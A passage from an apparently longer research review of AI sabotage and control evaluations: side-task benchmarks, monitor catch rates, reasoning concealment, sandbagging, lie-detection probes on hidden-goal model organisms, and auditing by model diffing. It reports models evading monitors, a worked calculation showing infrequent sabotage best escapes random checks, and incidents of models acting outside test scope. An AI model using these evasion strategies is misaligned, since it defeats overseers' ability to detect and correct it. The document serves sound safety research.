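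Instructions make an especially large difference for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its score rose from near zero to 9.2% with optimised instructions, because the model mentioned the side task less often in its reasoning. Even then, it did not clearly outscore Mythos Preview, which was tested without optimised instructions. The first result alone would have made Mythos 5 look much easier to monitor than it was.

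Reporting the best of several results also raises a score slightly by chance. Suppose a model's true rate is 15% with each of ten sets of instructions, and it does 100 runs with each. The standard error of each result is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

and the highest of ten such results will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, or roughly 20%. These numbers are only an illustration, but the effect exists whenever researchers choose the highest score and don't repeat the test with fresh runs. It is much too small to explain Mythos Preview's rise from 4–5% to about 16%.

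The threshold changed as well. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the threshold at which staff would review an internal run. If that was as strict as the one described in the 2025 risk report, which flagged only about 0.02% of actions, the monitor would have raised far fewer alarms than at a 1% false positive rate, which could explain part of the increase from 7.7% to 18%. Anthropic had also changed the monitor and the agent's instructions since the Opus 4.5 card, so nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the increase was due to the model.

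Comparisons within a single system card are much more reliable, since all the models in it usually face the same monitor. In these comparisons, Opus 4.6 gave itself away less than Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview was harder to catch than Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5.1 was about as hard to catch as Mythos Preview. These results suggest that the best Claude models of 2026 hide side tasks better than those of 2025 did. This ability has not risen steadily with each release, since Opus 5 came out after Mythos Preview and is easier to catch.

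### Sabotage on a Linux machine

Many SHADE-Arena tasks are office work, such as paying bills or booking travel, whereas AI developers mostly use their own models to write code and run computer systems. In 2026 Anthropic added tests closer to this work, which it adapted from task collections built by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Anthropic described Minimal-LinuxBench in the system card for Mythos Preview. The researchers had adapted 1,948 pairs of main and side tasks and drew 200 at random. Mythos Preview, working without extended reasoning, completed the side task in 69 of them, or about 35%. The monitor could read the whole record of each attempt. Anthropic took the results as evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't dramatically stealthier than Opus 4.6, but they were too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion.

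Anthropic later used *LinuxArena*, which Redwood developed with the company EquiStamp. The agent works on a real Linux machine, with a main task such as software engineering or system administration and a side task such as stealing a login credential or weakening a firewall rule. In the July 2026 tests, with Opus 4.6 as the monitor, Opus 5 completed its side task undetected in less than 1% of runs. This low score reflects poor concealment more than a lack of technical skill, since Opus 5 completed side tasks more often than other recent Opus models but the monitor caught nearly all of them.

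Mythos Preview scored much higher than the other models in the July tests, although Minimal-LinuxBench had shown no clear difference between it and Opus 4.6. The results may differ because the agents had extended reasoning in the July tests but not in the earlier ones. Mythos Preview's advantage on SHADE-Arena came mostly from leaving things out of its long reasoning, so the advantage would disappear in a test where models don't reason at length.

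Mythos 5.1 has the highest LinuxArena scores in the September 2026 card. Against an Opus 4.8 monitor, it completed the side task undetected in about 22% of runs without extended reasoning and 13% with it. Without extended reasoning, it completed the side task in about half of runs, detected or not, so the monitor missed about 44% of the completed side tasks (22% divided by 50%).

Anthropic had optimised the instructions for LinuxArena, and they helped Mythos 5.1 more than any other model. They also made most of the other models stealthier, but Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero whatever instructions it received.

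The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on another set of tasks, called ControlArena, and found it better than Mythos Preview at completing harmful side tasks undetected. Anthropic found it worse than Mythos Preview on both SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench. Anthropic thinks the most likely explanation is that the two organisations used different tasks and monitors. The Institute's own caveats include narrow tasks and limited effort to bring out the models' abilities.

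### SHUSHCAST

In January 2026, METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, published results from a small prototype test called SHUSHCAST. Unlike the system cards, SHUSHCAST compares agents and monitors from several companies. It has six main tasks and nine side tasks. The main tasks come from a collection METR uses to measure models' abilities, and range from looking up an election result on Wikipedia, which takes a person about two minutes, to a machine learning exercise that takes several hours.

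Some of the side tasks are harmful, such as installing a software package with a known security hole, and others are harmless, such as counting the odd numbers in a short list or copying a line of text into a file. METR included the harmless ones to test whether a monitor could notice any task the user hadn't asked for. The monitor estimates the probability that the agent was pursuing one, and METR sets the threshold so that 5% of runs without a side task exceed it.

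More capable monitors caught more agents, and more capable agents evaded detection more often. METR measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, roughly the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When the monitor couldn't read the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent did the side task without being caught. This fits the SHADE-Arena results, in which Opus 4.6 did far better against a Sonnet 4 monitor than against a monitor based on itself.

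Most of the agents were not subtle. Older ones sometimes announced the side task in their messages, and even GPT-5, the most capable agent METR tested, often behaved suspiciously. Monitors usually noticed the unrelated behaviour but sometimes decided that it wasn't suspicious enough to flag. That may be reasonable when the side task is harmless, such as copying an odd line of text into the agent's notes, so evasion rates from SHUSHCAST shouldn't be read as evasion rates for sabotage.

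Some side tasks also leave a monitor little evidence. For example, an agent can count odd numbers entirely in its reasoning and then write down a single digit, so a monitor that can't see the reasoning has only that digit to go on. METR plans to separate tasks that test whether a model can act covertly from tasks that test whether it can calculate without showing its work.

The test is small, which adds a lot of noise. The threshold depends on about six of the 120 innocent runs. When METR accounted for this, the confidence interval for the evasion rate was around 50 percentage points wide for some pairs of agent and monitor.

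### How much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's full reasoning, so METR could compare monitors that read it with monitors that saw only the agent's messages and actions. On average, monitors without the reasoning caught 52% of the runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task, and monitors with it caught 80%.

METR originally reported catch rates of 39% without the reasoning and 92% with it. It corrected these to 30% and 88% in January 2026, and to 52% and 80% that July. The July figures show a gain of 28 percentage points, but METR's summary of the study still reports the outdated gain of more than 50 points, which matches the earlier rates.

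Letting monitors read Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning raised their average catch rate only from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of that reasoning, which may have left out incriminating details. Monitors also caught this agent so often from its actions alone that there was less room for improvement. METR cautions against comparing the two agents directly because it counted different runs for each.

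Anthropic's tests measure the same thing more roughly, because a private scratchpad both gives an agent somewhere to plan and hides the plan from the monitor, and the score combines the two benefits. Opus 4 scored 26% with a private scratchpad and zero with readable reasoning. Opus 4.6 scored 46% and 18%, so its undetected successes still fell by more than half when its reasoning was readable. Mythos 5.1 scored about 25% and 16–17%, so it kept about two thirds of its undetected successes.

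The scores come from different versions of the test, but the ratio within each card is less sensitive to those differences. This ratio suggests that Anthropic's monitors gain less from reading the reasoning of newer models. Mythos 5.1 also writes very little reasoning during these tasks, even at the highest setting. On SHADE-Arena, its best results were almost identical whether extended reasoning was off, at the lowest setting or at the highest. Opus 4.6 had needed to reason at length about the side task, which revealed what it was doing, but Mythos 5.1 could often complete one without such reasoning.

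Researchers also test directly whether a model can control what its reasoning reveals. They ask it to answer difficult science and general knowledge questions while following a simple rule in its reasoning, such as not using a certain word. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 followed such rules 64% of the time, Mythos Preview 78% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 30%. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was better at this than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, and considers this weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is harder to monitor. The evidence is weak because avoiding a word while answering a physics question is much easier than planning sabotage without mentioning it.

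A related test measures only whether a model can keep a secret. Anthropic gives the model a password and tells it never to reveal the password, even in its reasoning. An automated investigator then tries to extract the password over a long conversation. The model doesn't need the password for anything, so it could pass by never mentioning it. Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 kept the password secret longest in the June 2026 tests, but none of the models was especially reliable over many turns. A model can therefore keep a side task out of its reasoning fairly well during a single run and still reveal a secret under persistent questioning, which is closer to what happens in an audit.

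If reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on what agents do. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 completed more than 60% of its side tasks, and a weak monitor given only the agent's actions did little better than chance at detecting them, with an AUROC below 0.6. A more capable monitor did much better but still missed some side tasks. The Institute also found that Mythos 5 was often less subtle when it acted without reasoning first, so an agent that avoids incriminating itself in its reasoning may leave clearer evidence in its actions. In conclusions published in Anthropic's system card for the model, the Institute warned that Mythos 5 continues trends that, unless developers intervene, could undermine safeguards such as reading a model's reasoning.

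## What an instructed side task shows about a model with an objective of its own

SHADE-Arena tests models that are following instructions, but developers worry more about a model that sabotages their work when nobody has told it to. They get from one to the other by an argument with three premises:

- An instructed model does its best to complete the side task unnoticed.
- The test is no harder than real sabotage would be.
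- The model usually fails anyway.

If all three are true, a model of similar ability with an objective of its own should usually fail too. This argument is useful because it doesn't require knowing the model's objective. A hidden objective that an audit missed matters less if the model lacks the skill to act on it in secret.

In its 2025 risk report, Anthropic used the argument to support its claim that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, "even when prompted to do so". Besides SHADE-Arena, Anthropic cited Opus 4's similarity to earlier models, its frequent mistakes on long tasks, and two other tests. One measured whether the model could do deliberately bad machine learning research without a weaker monitor noticing, and the other whether it could get away with blatant sabotage when nobody was checking all of its work.

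### Whether an instructed model does its best

In *elicitation*, researchers try to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic made what it called a moderate effort at this with Opus 4, trying different prompts and some small-scale fine-tuning, which didn't help. It said better prompts might noticeably improve the results, as optimised instructions later did for Claude Mythos 5.

METR reports the same weakness in SHUSHCAST, its side-task test. METR had made no special effort to get agents to hide what they were doing, and only a small minority of runs showed an interesting strategy for hiding it. Developers don't train their models to pursue a secret task alongside an open one, and METR saw no strong reason to expect ordinary training to produce the skill. It plans to put more work into eliciting reasonable strategies. Until then, its results mostly show how monitors perform against agents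 that aren't very good at pursuing a side task covertly.

Poor elicitation of the monitors has the opposite effect, making agents look stealthier than they are. When a run was too long for a monitor to read, METR counted it as not suspicious at all. This happened in 23% of the runs given to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% of those given to DeepSeek R1. METR plans to fix this by splitting long records into pieces.

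Refusals are another problem, because a model is unlikely to refuse an objective of its own. OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused SHUSHCAST's harmful side tasks, and often refused a harmless one that involved installing and running an encryption tool. METR partly addresses the problem by also reporting results for only the runs in which the agent completed the side task. That allows a fairer comparison between agents, although the tasks a model agrees to do may not be typical of the ones that matter.

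Even a willing model has to decide how much risk to take. In Anthropic's research test, Opus 4 generally either did such obviously bad work that the monitor caught it often enough, or did adequate work and so sabotaged nothing. The test with intermittent checks is more directly about this choice. Suppose a developer checks a random 10% of a model's 1,000 tasks, and always recognises sabotage in the tasks it checks. If the model sabotages each task with probability q, the chance that it succeeds at least once and never gets caught is

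(1 − 0.1q)¹⁰⁰⁰ − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰

where (1 − 0.1q)¹⁰⁰⁰ is the chance that no check turns up sabotage and (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ is the chance that there was no sabotage to find. A model that sabotaged every task would have almost no chance. At one task in 100 its chance is 37%, and at about 2.6 tasks in 1,000 it reaches a maximum of about 70%. The model needs to be patient more than it needs to be skilful.

Opus 4 did extremely badly in the versions of this test that Anthropic considered most realistic. It was somewhat competent when the work that would be checked looked obviously different from the rest. Anthropic used only the standard prompt, so this result too may understate the model's ability.

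In SHADE-Arena, the agent normally has to attempt its side task in the run it is given. A model with its own objective could wait for a better opportunity, much as the early version of Claude Mythos Preview did when Anthropic let it choose its attempts.

### Failing on purpose

A model with a hidden objective would also have a motive for doing badly on a test of sabotage. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 had done this. All three tests monitored the model's reasoning in some form, so Opus 4 would have had to work out, without using its extended reasoning, that it was being tested and should incriminate itself. It would also have had to show almost no sign of its real motive anywhere else Anthropic looked.

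METR reviewed the risk report before publication, with access to the unredacted version. METR's main disagreement, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was over whether a model needs to write anything down to hide its aims. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that these tests wouldn't expose. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning, especially if training had penalised it for including them.

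Some training had put pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. Anthropic says it has moved away from such training in newer models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. METR still considered hidden reasoning on this scale unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and the record of earlier models.

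Anthropic and METR also disagreed about what a model would gain by pretending to be weak. Anthropic argued that a model that seems unreliable gets less work and less access, which would defeat most purposes. METR replied that the model might benefit from misleading researchers about the longer-term trend while it waited for a more capable successor or a better opportunity.

I think METR's point about unwritten reasoning matters even if no model ever fails a test on purpose.

 

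An instructed model has to read its side task and work out what to do about it, and Opus 4 usually revealed its side task while doing so. A model that picked up an objective in training might act on it from habit, without planning. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on sabotaged work after deleting the reasoning behind it, which could produce such habits. So a model with its own objective could be harder to catch than an instructed model of the same general ability.

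### Whether the test is as easy as real sabotage

SHADE-Arena's simulated bank accounts and inboxes differ from a developer's real systems in ways that could make sabotage easier or harder. Real work offers far more opportunities for it, and some of the work goes unchecked. But a side task of a few steps is much simpler than, for example, running an unauthorised copy of a model for weeks. Most of SHUSHCAST's side tasks are also short and easy, and METR wants a larger and more varied set before it draws conclusions about which kinds are hard to monitor.

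Anthropic finds its evidence strongly reassuring about sabotage that needs a long series of reliable, undetected steps, but less reassuring about harm from a single action. METR suggested stating the claim about Opus 4 more precisely, in terms of the length of task that the model couldn't complete covertly. It also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR thought current systems might be able to do either if a company took no precautions.

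*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) observes that recent cases of AI agents hacking other companies left plenty of evidence in the agents' reasoning and in system logs, and concludes that current models still seem relatively bad at concealment. This agrees with the low scores on side-task tests, but real incidents are only a rough check, because any that left no traces would be missing from the known cases.

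Test scenarios can also look artificial, and a model that notices may behave differently. In Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 4 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in about 5% of conversations, and Anthropic saw no significant change in its behaviour in those cases. METR was not persuaded, because recognising a test may be simple enough for a model to do without writing out any reasoning. METR recommended directly measuring whether models can tell tests from real use, including after fine-tuning them to do this well. By the time the review was finished, Anthropic had seen warning signs in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were more aware of being evaluated.

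Suspecting a test may not always make models behave better, which makes this harder to correct for. A model that thinks a scenario is a game may do things it would avoid in real work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

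A related problem occurred in a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. The two explanations imply very different behaviour outside a test, and the improvement alone can't show which is right.

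### When nobody gives the instruction

An instructed side task doesn't show whether a model's own preferences affect its work at all. The UK AI Security Institute studied this question in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, February 2026). The paper notes that a model can't strategically pursue a misaligned goal unless its preferences influence what it does. The researchers measured how much five leading models liked various entities, using two independent methods that gave highly consistent results. They then looked for effects of those preferences in tasks where the models weren't told to act on them.

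All five models gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and refused more often when asked to recommend donating to a less preferred entity. Preferences had a much less clear effect on task performance. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the work benefited a preferred entity, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. On complex agentic tasks, which are the closest to SHADE-Arena, there was no evidence that preferences affected performance.

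*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a similar gap between preferences and behaviour. It studied seven other models' preferences among religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were consistent.

These results are mildly reassuring about the models' propensities. They show that a model can have a stable preference, and let it influence its advice, without doing worse work for the side it likes less. But a mild preference for one entity over another is much weaker than an objective that a model would take risks for. The findings also don't fix the flaw in the argument from failed sabotage, which is about what a model could do if it had such an objective.

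### From instructed sabotage to trained-in goals

A detection method that works on instructed sabotage may not work on a model whose objective is in its weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the same kind of detector on both. They trained probes on a new dataset called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), which contains 163,016 conversations. Half of them end with the assistant saying something false that it should know is false.

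The researchers avoided labeling intent. In nearly all of FIBS, the conversation itself shows that the assistant's statement is false, for example because a tool has just returned a different result. They call this a *contextual* falsehood. Identifying an *introspective* falsehood, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, requires knowing something about the particular model.

To use a probe on an agent, researchers insert a question after each tool call. On SHADE-Arena, the question was "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the agent's answer, and score the step by the difference between the probe's outputs on the two answers. The filled-in "No" makes an agent that has been working on a side task state a falsehood, even if it would otherwise have said nothing about the task.

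This worked well. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On the largest Qwen model, with false alarms limited to 1% of innocent steps, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. (The comparison is a little unfair to some commercial monitors, whose providers blocked many of the requests.)

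However, a SHADE-Arena agent has its side task written in its system prompt, while a model with its own objective has no such text in its context. When the agent denies doing anything extra, it contradicts text it can still read, which makes the denial much like the falsehoods in the training data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight model organisms, all built on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven came from *Did you lie?*, including one that invents citations when asked about AI safety. The researchers built the eighth, which steers enterprise customers who need computing power towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaves normally with free-tier users. They asked each organism about its real goal and about goals it didn't have. The false denial and the true one could be word for word the same, so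 a monitor reading only the text couldn't tell them apart.

Detection carried over to most of the organisms, but not as reliably:

| What the probe had to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Side-task steps on SHADE-Arena, best probe | 0.987 |
| False denials by five of the eight organisms | 0.904–0.997 |
| False denials by the two gender organisms | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| False denials by the maths-sandbagging organism | 0.63 |

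This is a much better result than the one in *Did you lie?*, where probes were ineffective on hidden goals, but it does not yet provide a method for finding an unknown objective. Each organism had its own probe, so only the training data and method were reused across organisms. The questions also named the goal, so an auditor who didn't know it would have to guess it first, or try a long list of candidates and accept some false alarms.

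The researchers' choice of examples may also have made the task easier. They kept a false denial only if a monitor reading the organism's reasoning had flagged it as a lie. This gave them cleaner labels but removed the cases METR was worried about, in which a model denies its goal without any sign of lying in its reasoning. The probes also did not clearly beat a much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to an admission and a denial. That method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, and the high-capacity probe had a median of 0.908.

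The probe may have failed on the maths-sandbagging organism because of how that organism behaves. Hollinsworth and colleagues give evidence that it doesn't necessarily believe it has a hidden goal when they ask, in which case its denial isn't a lie. When they put an example of its hidden behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also makes the denial closer to a contextual falsehood, so the result doesn't show that the probe can detect the goal without such an example.

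The Bird Labs organism has a more worrying limitation. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials on the enterprise tier but only 2% on the free tier, no better than flagging answers at random. The researchers suggest that training may have given the model a separate free-tier persona that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who never claimed to be an enterprise customer would find nothing, even with the right question. For this reason, the researchers say that ambitious audits before release will have to wait for a better understanding of personas.

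The study also tested the probes on falsehoods that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The test left out answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive. It is still the study's best evidence that detection works beyond model organisms, although repeating an official position is much simpler than hiding a plan.

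### How developers use the two kinds of test

In a risk report, side-task tests support the claim that a model couldn't hide sabotage, and tests on model organisms support the claim that an audit would have found a dangerous goal. Anthropic's 2025 report focuses on Claude Opus 4 and sets conditions under which its conclusions would apply to another model. Anthropic decided Opus 4.1 met those conditions but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The case for Opus 4.1 therefore depends on Opus 4's test results, on what those results imply about a model with its own objective, and on the two models being alike.

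METR agreed that the risk from both models was low. It based its confidence that the report covered Opus 4.1 partly on details of how the models differed, which Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR thought the redaction was reasonable, but other readers can't check that part of its reasoning.

Each claim is also used as evidence for the other. Anthropic argues that Opus 4 couldn't have fooled the audit because it is bad at covert action. It also argues that Opus 4 wasn't faking its poor results on covert action, because it showed no sign of a deceptive motive in the audit or in ordinary use. There is other evidence for both claims, so the argument isn't simply circular. But a model that could recognise a test and hide its aims without writing anything down would undermine both claims.

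METR thought that Anthropic had somewhat overstated the evidence from model organisms. The two exercises Anthropic cited both used a model with the invented reward-model biases, so they are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. That model's habits were common, surprising and easy to trigger, and METR wasn't surprised that auditors caught them, especially with access to the training data. It was unsure whether the same methods would catch rarer or more sophisticated behaviors. It also recommended testing Anthropic's monitors on model organisms, which would combine the two kinds of test.

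Anthropic has kept the general form of the argument but changed its parts. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 separately claims that the model cannot undermine its own alignment assessment. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview divides covert ability into reasoning opaquely, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that these capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of evaluations more common, than Anthropic believes.

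Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level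 of risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Those conclusions rest mostly on the models' limited abilities, and each more capable model is likely to weaken that part of the case.

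## Traces of training that give the planted objective away

Researchers usually plant an objective by fine-tuning a finished model on examples that all concern one subject. A model that developed an objective by itself would have picked it up while training on a huge range of material. Narrow fine-tuning may leave its own traces, and an auditing tool that relies on them will look better on model organisms than it would on a naturally acquired objective. AuditBench gives some reason to suspect this, since its document-trained models were much easier to audit than its transcript-trained ones.

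### Subtracting the base model

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such marks with a simple method. They ran a model organism and its base model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each token position j, they calculated the average difference

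δ_j = mean of (h_j in the organism − h_j in the base model)

Random web text is rarely related to the organism's training, so if the training had changed the model only in relevant situations, δ should contain little of interest.

They read δ in two ways. The first, Patchscope, uses a prompt containing several words, each followed by a copy of itself. The researchers insert a multiple of δ at the last token, and the model continues the pattern by predicting words that δ resembles. In the second, they steer the organism with δ while it answers unrelated questions.

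Both methods revealed what the organisms had learnt. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top Patchscope words were relevant to the training subject. Minder and colleagues also asked steered organisms for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An organism trained on false facts about baking produced something like a cake recipe. Another, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". So δ doesn't simply reproduce the words in the training data, at least in that organism.

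To test whether this would help an auditor, the researchers gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained to do. The 33 organisms were built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and 20 of them had learnt false facts from documents. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and a 4 or 5 meant that it had also found important details.

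| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The readings and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| The readings alone | 82% | 24% |
| No readings, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

An agent that had the readings but never questioned the organism did far better than one that asked it 50 questions without the readings. In most of the successes, though, the agent identified only the broad subject. Learning that the subject is cakes gives an auditor a good start, but the auditor still has to find out what the model gets wrong about them.

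Minder and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary chat training, the broad fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and found few or no detectable traces. In another test, they subtracted a pretrained model's activations from an organism's, so that the difference included both the chat training and the small amount of narrow training that later planted the facts. The agent identified the planted facts about as well as before.

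This suggests that an objective picked up during broad training would be much harder to read this way. The evidence is not conclusive, because ordinary chat training has no single subject for δ to reveal. A later study tried a fairer test, planting a specific behaviour during broad training.

### Why the marks appear, and what ordinary data does to them

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related text more likely in every context, without learning when cakes are relevant.

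They tested this by undoing the change in the direction of δ while leaving the rest of the fine-tuning in place. If P is the projection onto δ, the altered activation is

h̃ = P·h(base) + (I − P)·h(organism)

where I is the identity matrix. With this change, all three models they tested became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text. On the third, the effect on web text was about as large as the effect of replacing an arbitrary direction, so it showed nothing either way. The results fit the idea that the models had learnt a bias that helped with the training documents and was a nuisance elsewhere.

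The obvious remedy is to make the training data less uniform. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and added different amounts of web text. Even 4,000 samples made the traces much weaker. With 40,000 samples, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting.

Adding web text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, much more in Llama 3.2 1B than in the other two. This makes the result harder to interpret. If a tool fails on a model trained with added web text, the marks may have gone, or there may be less of the behaviour left to find. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to.

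### Other ways to read the same marks

Mixing in web text hides the marks from one tool better than from another. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs instead of their activations. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ, called a logit. For each context x in ordinary text, the method calculates

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_organism(v, x) − ℓ_base(v, x)

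and takes the tokens with the largest increases, typically the top 100. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists across about 1,000 passages, reading the first 30 positions of each. A word that the organism always favours slightly will rank near the top even if the organism never actually writes it.

Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues did at every mixing ratio, including two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data, and their agent also got better grades. Minder and colleagues' method may therefore find no traces of training in a model organism when a better method would.

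Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on the Llama replication with 52 invented reward-model biases. The top tokens included several versions of "AI", "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and a number of chemical elements. They matched these and other tokens to at least a third of the biases, but they already had the list of biases and counted fairly vague tokens such as "math" and "Tech". An auditor without the list would have excellent leads but would not yet know the objective.

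The same method can easily detect features of the training data that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Kocher and colleagues applied a version that sorts tokens into groups to an organism trained on false facts about both baking and comments in Python code. One group consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalised words from the headings of the synthetic documents. These fragments don't point to a worrying objective, but an auditor could use them to tell that someone had trained the model on artificial documents.

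Researchers can also look for traces of training in the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each matrix. It reports substantial gains on AuditBench's document-trained models and concludes that fine-tuning concentrates behavioural changes in a few directions. This concentration is less surprising for AuditBench, whose builders planted each behaviour with a rank-64 adapter. Unlike training that adjusts all of a model's weights, such an adapter can change each weight matrix in at most 64 directions, out of thousands.

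### Ranking outputs by how much they surprise another model

In 2026, a small team of independent researchers described another method, which borrows from work on extracting memorised training data. They have the organism continue many short openings, then use a trusted reference model to pick out the continuations most likely to reveal what the organism has learnt.

The ranking uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

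perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The method ranks continuations by the gap between the reference model's perplexity and the organism's.

Suppose the organism writes a routine sentence about the weather, which has a perplexity of 5 under the organism and 6 under the reference model. It then writes a sentence about an AI system called PRISM-4 that favours Russia, with perplexities of 4 and 40. The gap is 1 for the first sentence and 36 for the second, so the second goes to the top of the list. The organism predicts both sentences well, but only the second depends on something the reference model hasn't learnt.

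On many public model organisms, the team often found text revealing the planted behaviour among the top 10 or top 100 continuations. Some of it was training data copied word for word. AuditBench models sometimes leak such data without any prompting. The team reports that an auditor given the top-ranked continuations achieved an average detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench, higher than with any other tool evaluated so far, and nearly perfect results on document-trained models.

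Those two results imply a much lower rate on transcript-trained models. If the average covers equal numbers of document-trained and transcript-trained models, and the rate on document-trained models is close to 100%, the rate on transcript-trained models must be about 46%. That would be well below the average, though still better than the roughly 31% that scaffolded text completion achieved on transcript-trained models. The lower rate is more relevant for a model that never read a description of its own behaviour.

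The team thinks these leaks are a problem for model organisms meant to stand in for future deceptive models, because those models would not have the leaks. It suggests that people who build organisms to test auditing tools should aim for ones that resist this method.

### The same quirk, trained seven ways

These results show that training leaves detectable traces in model organisms, but not how much the traces depend on the training method. Comparing existing organisms can't settle that, because they also differ in how often they show their planted behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, a study of 61 organisms, Szablewski and colleagues trained the same quirks in several ways and made sure that each version showed its quirk about equally often.

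Each quirk consists of a trigger and a reaction. One group of models gives false advice about baking cakes, based on eight planted facts. Another leans towards Italian dishes when the conversation is about food. The third brings up submarines when the subject is military.

Six of the seven training methods start with a finished assistant and train it on transcripts, on synthetic documents or with DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh puts the quirk into the assistant's normal training. The developers of OLMo 2, a model with about a billion weights, published its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could rerun its DPO stage from the preceding checkpoint with small changes. For the Italian food quirk, they rewrote the preferred answers in about 1.2% of the preference pairs. For all the quirks, the altered or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of a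 dataset of 378,301 pairs.

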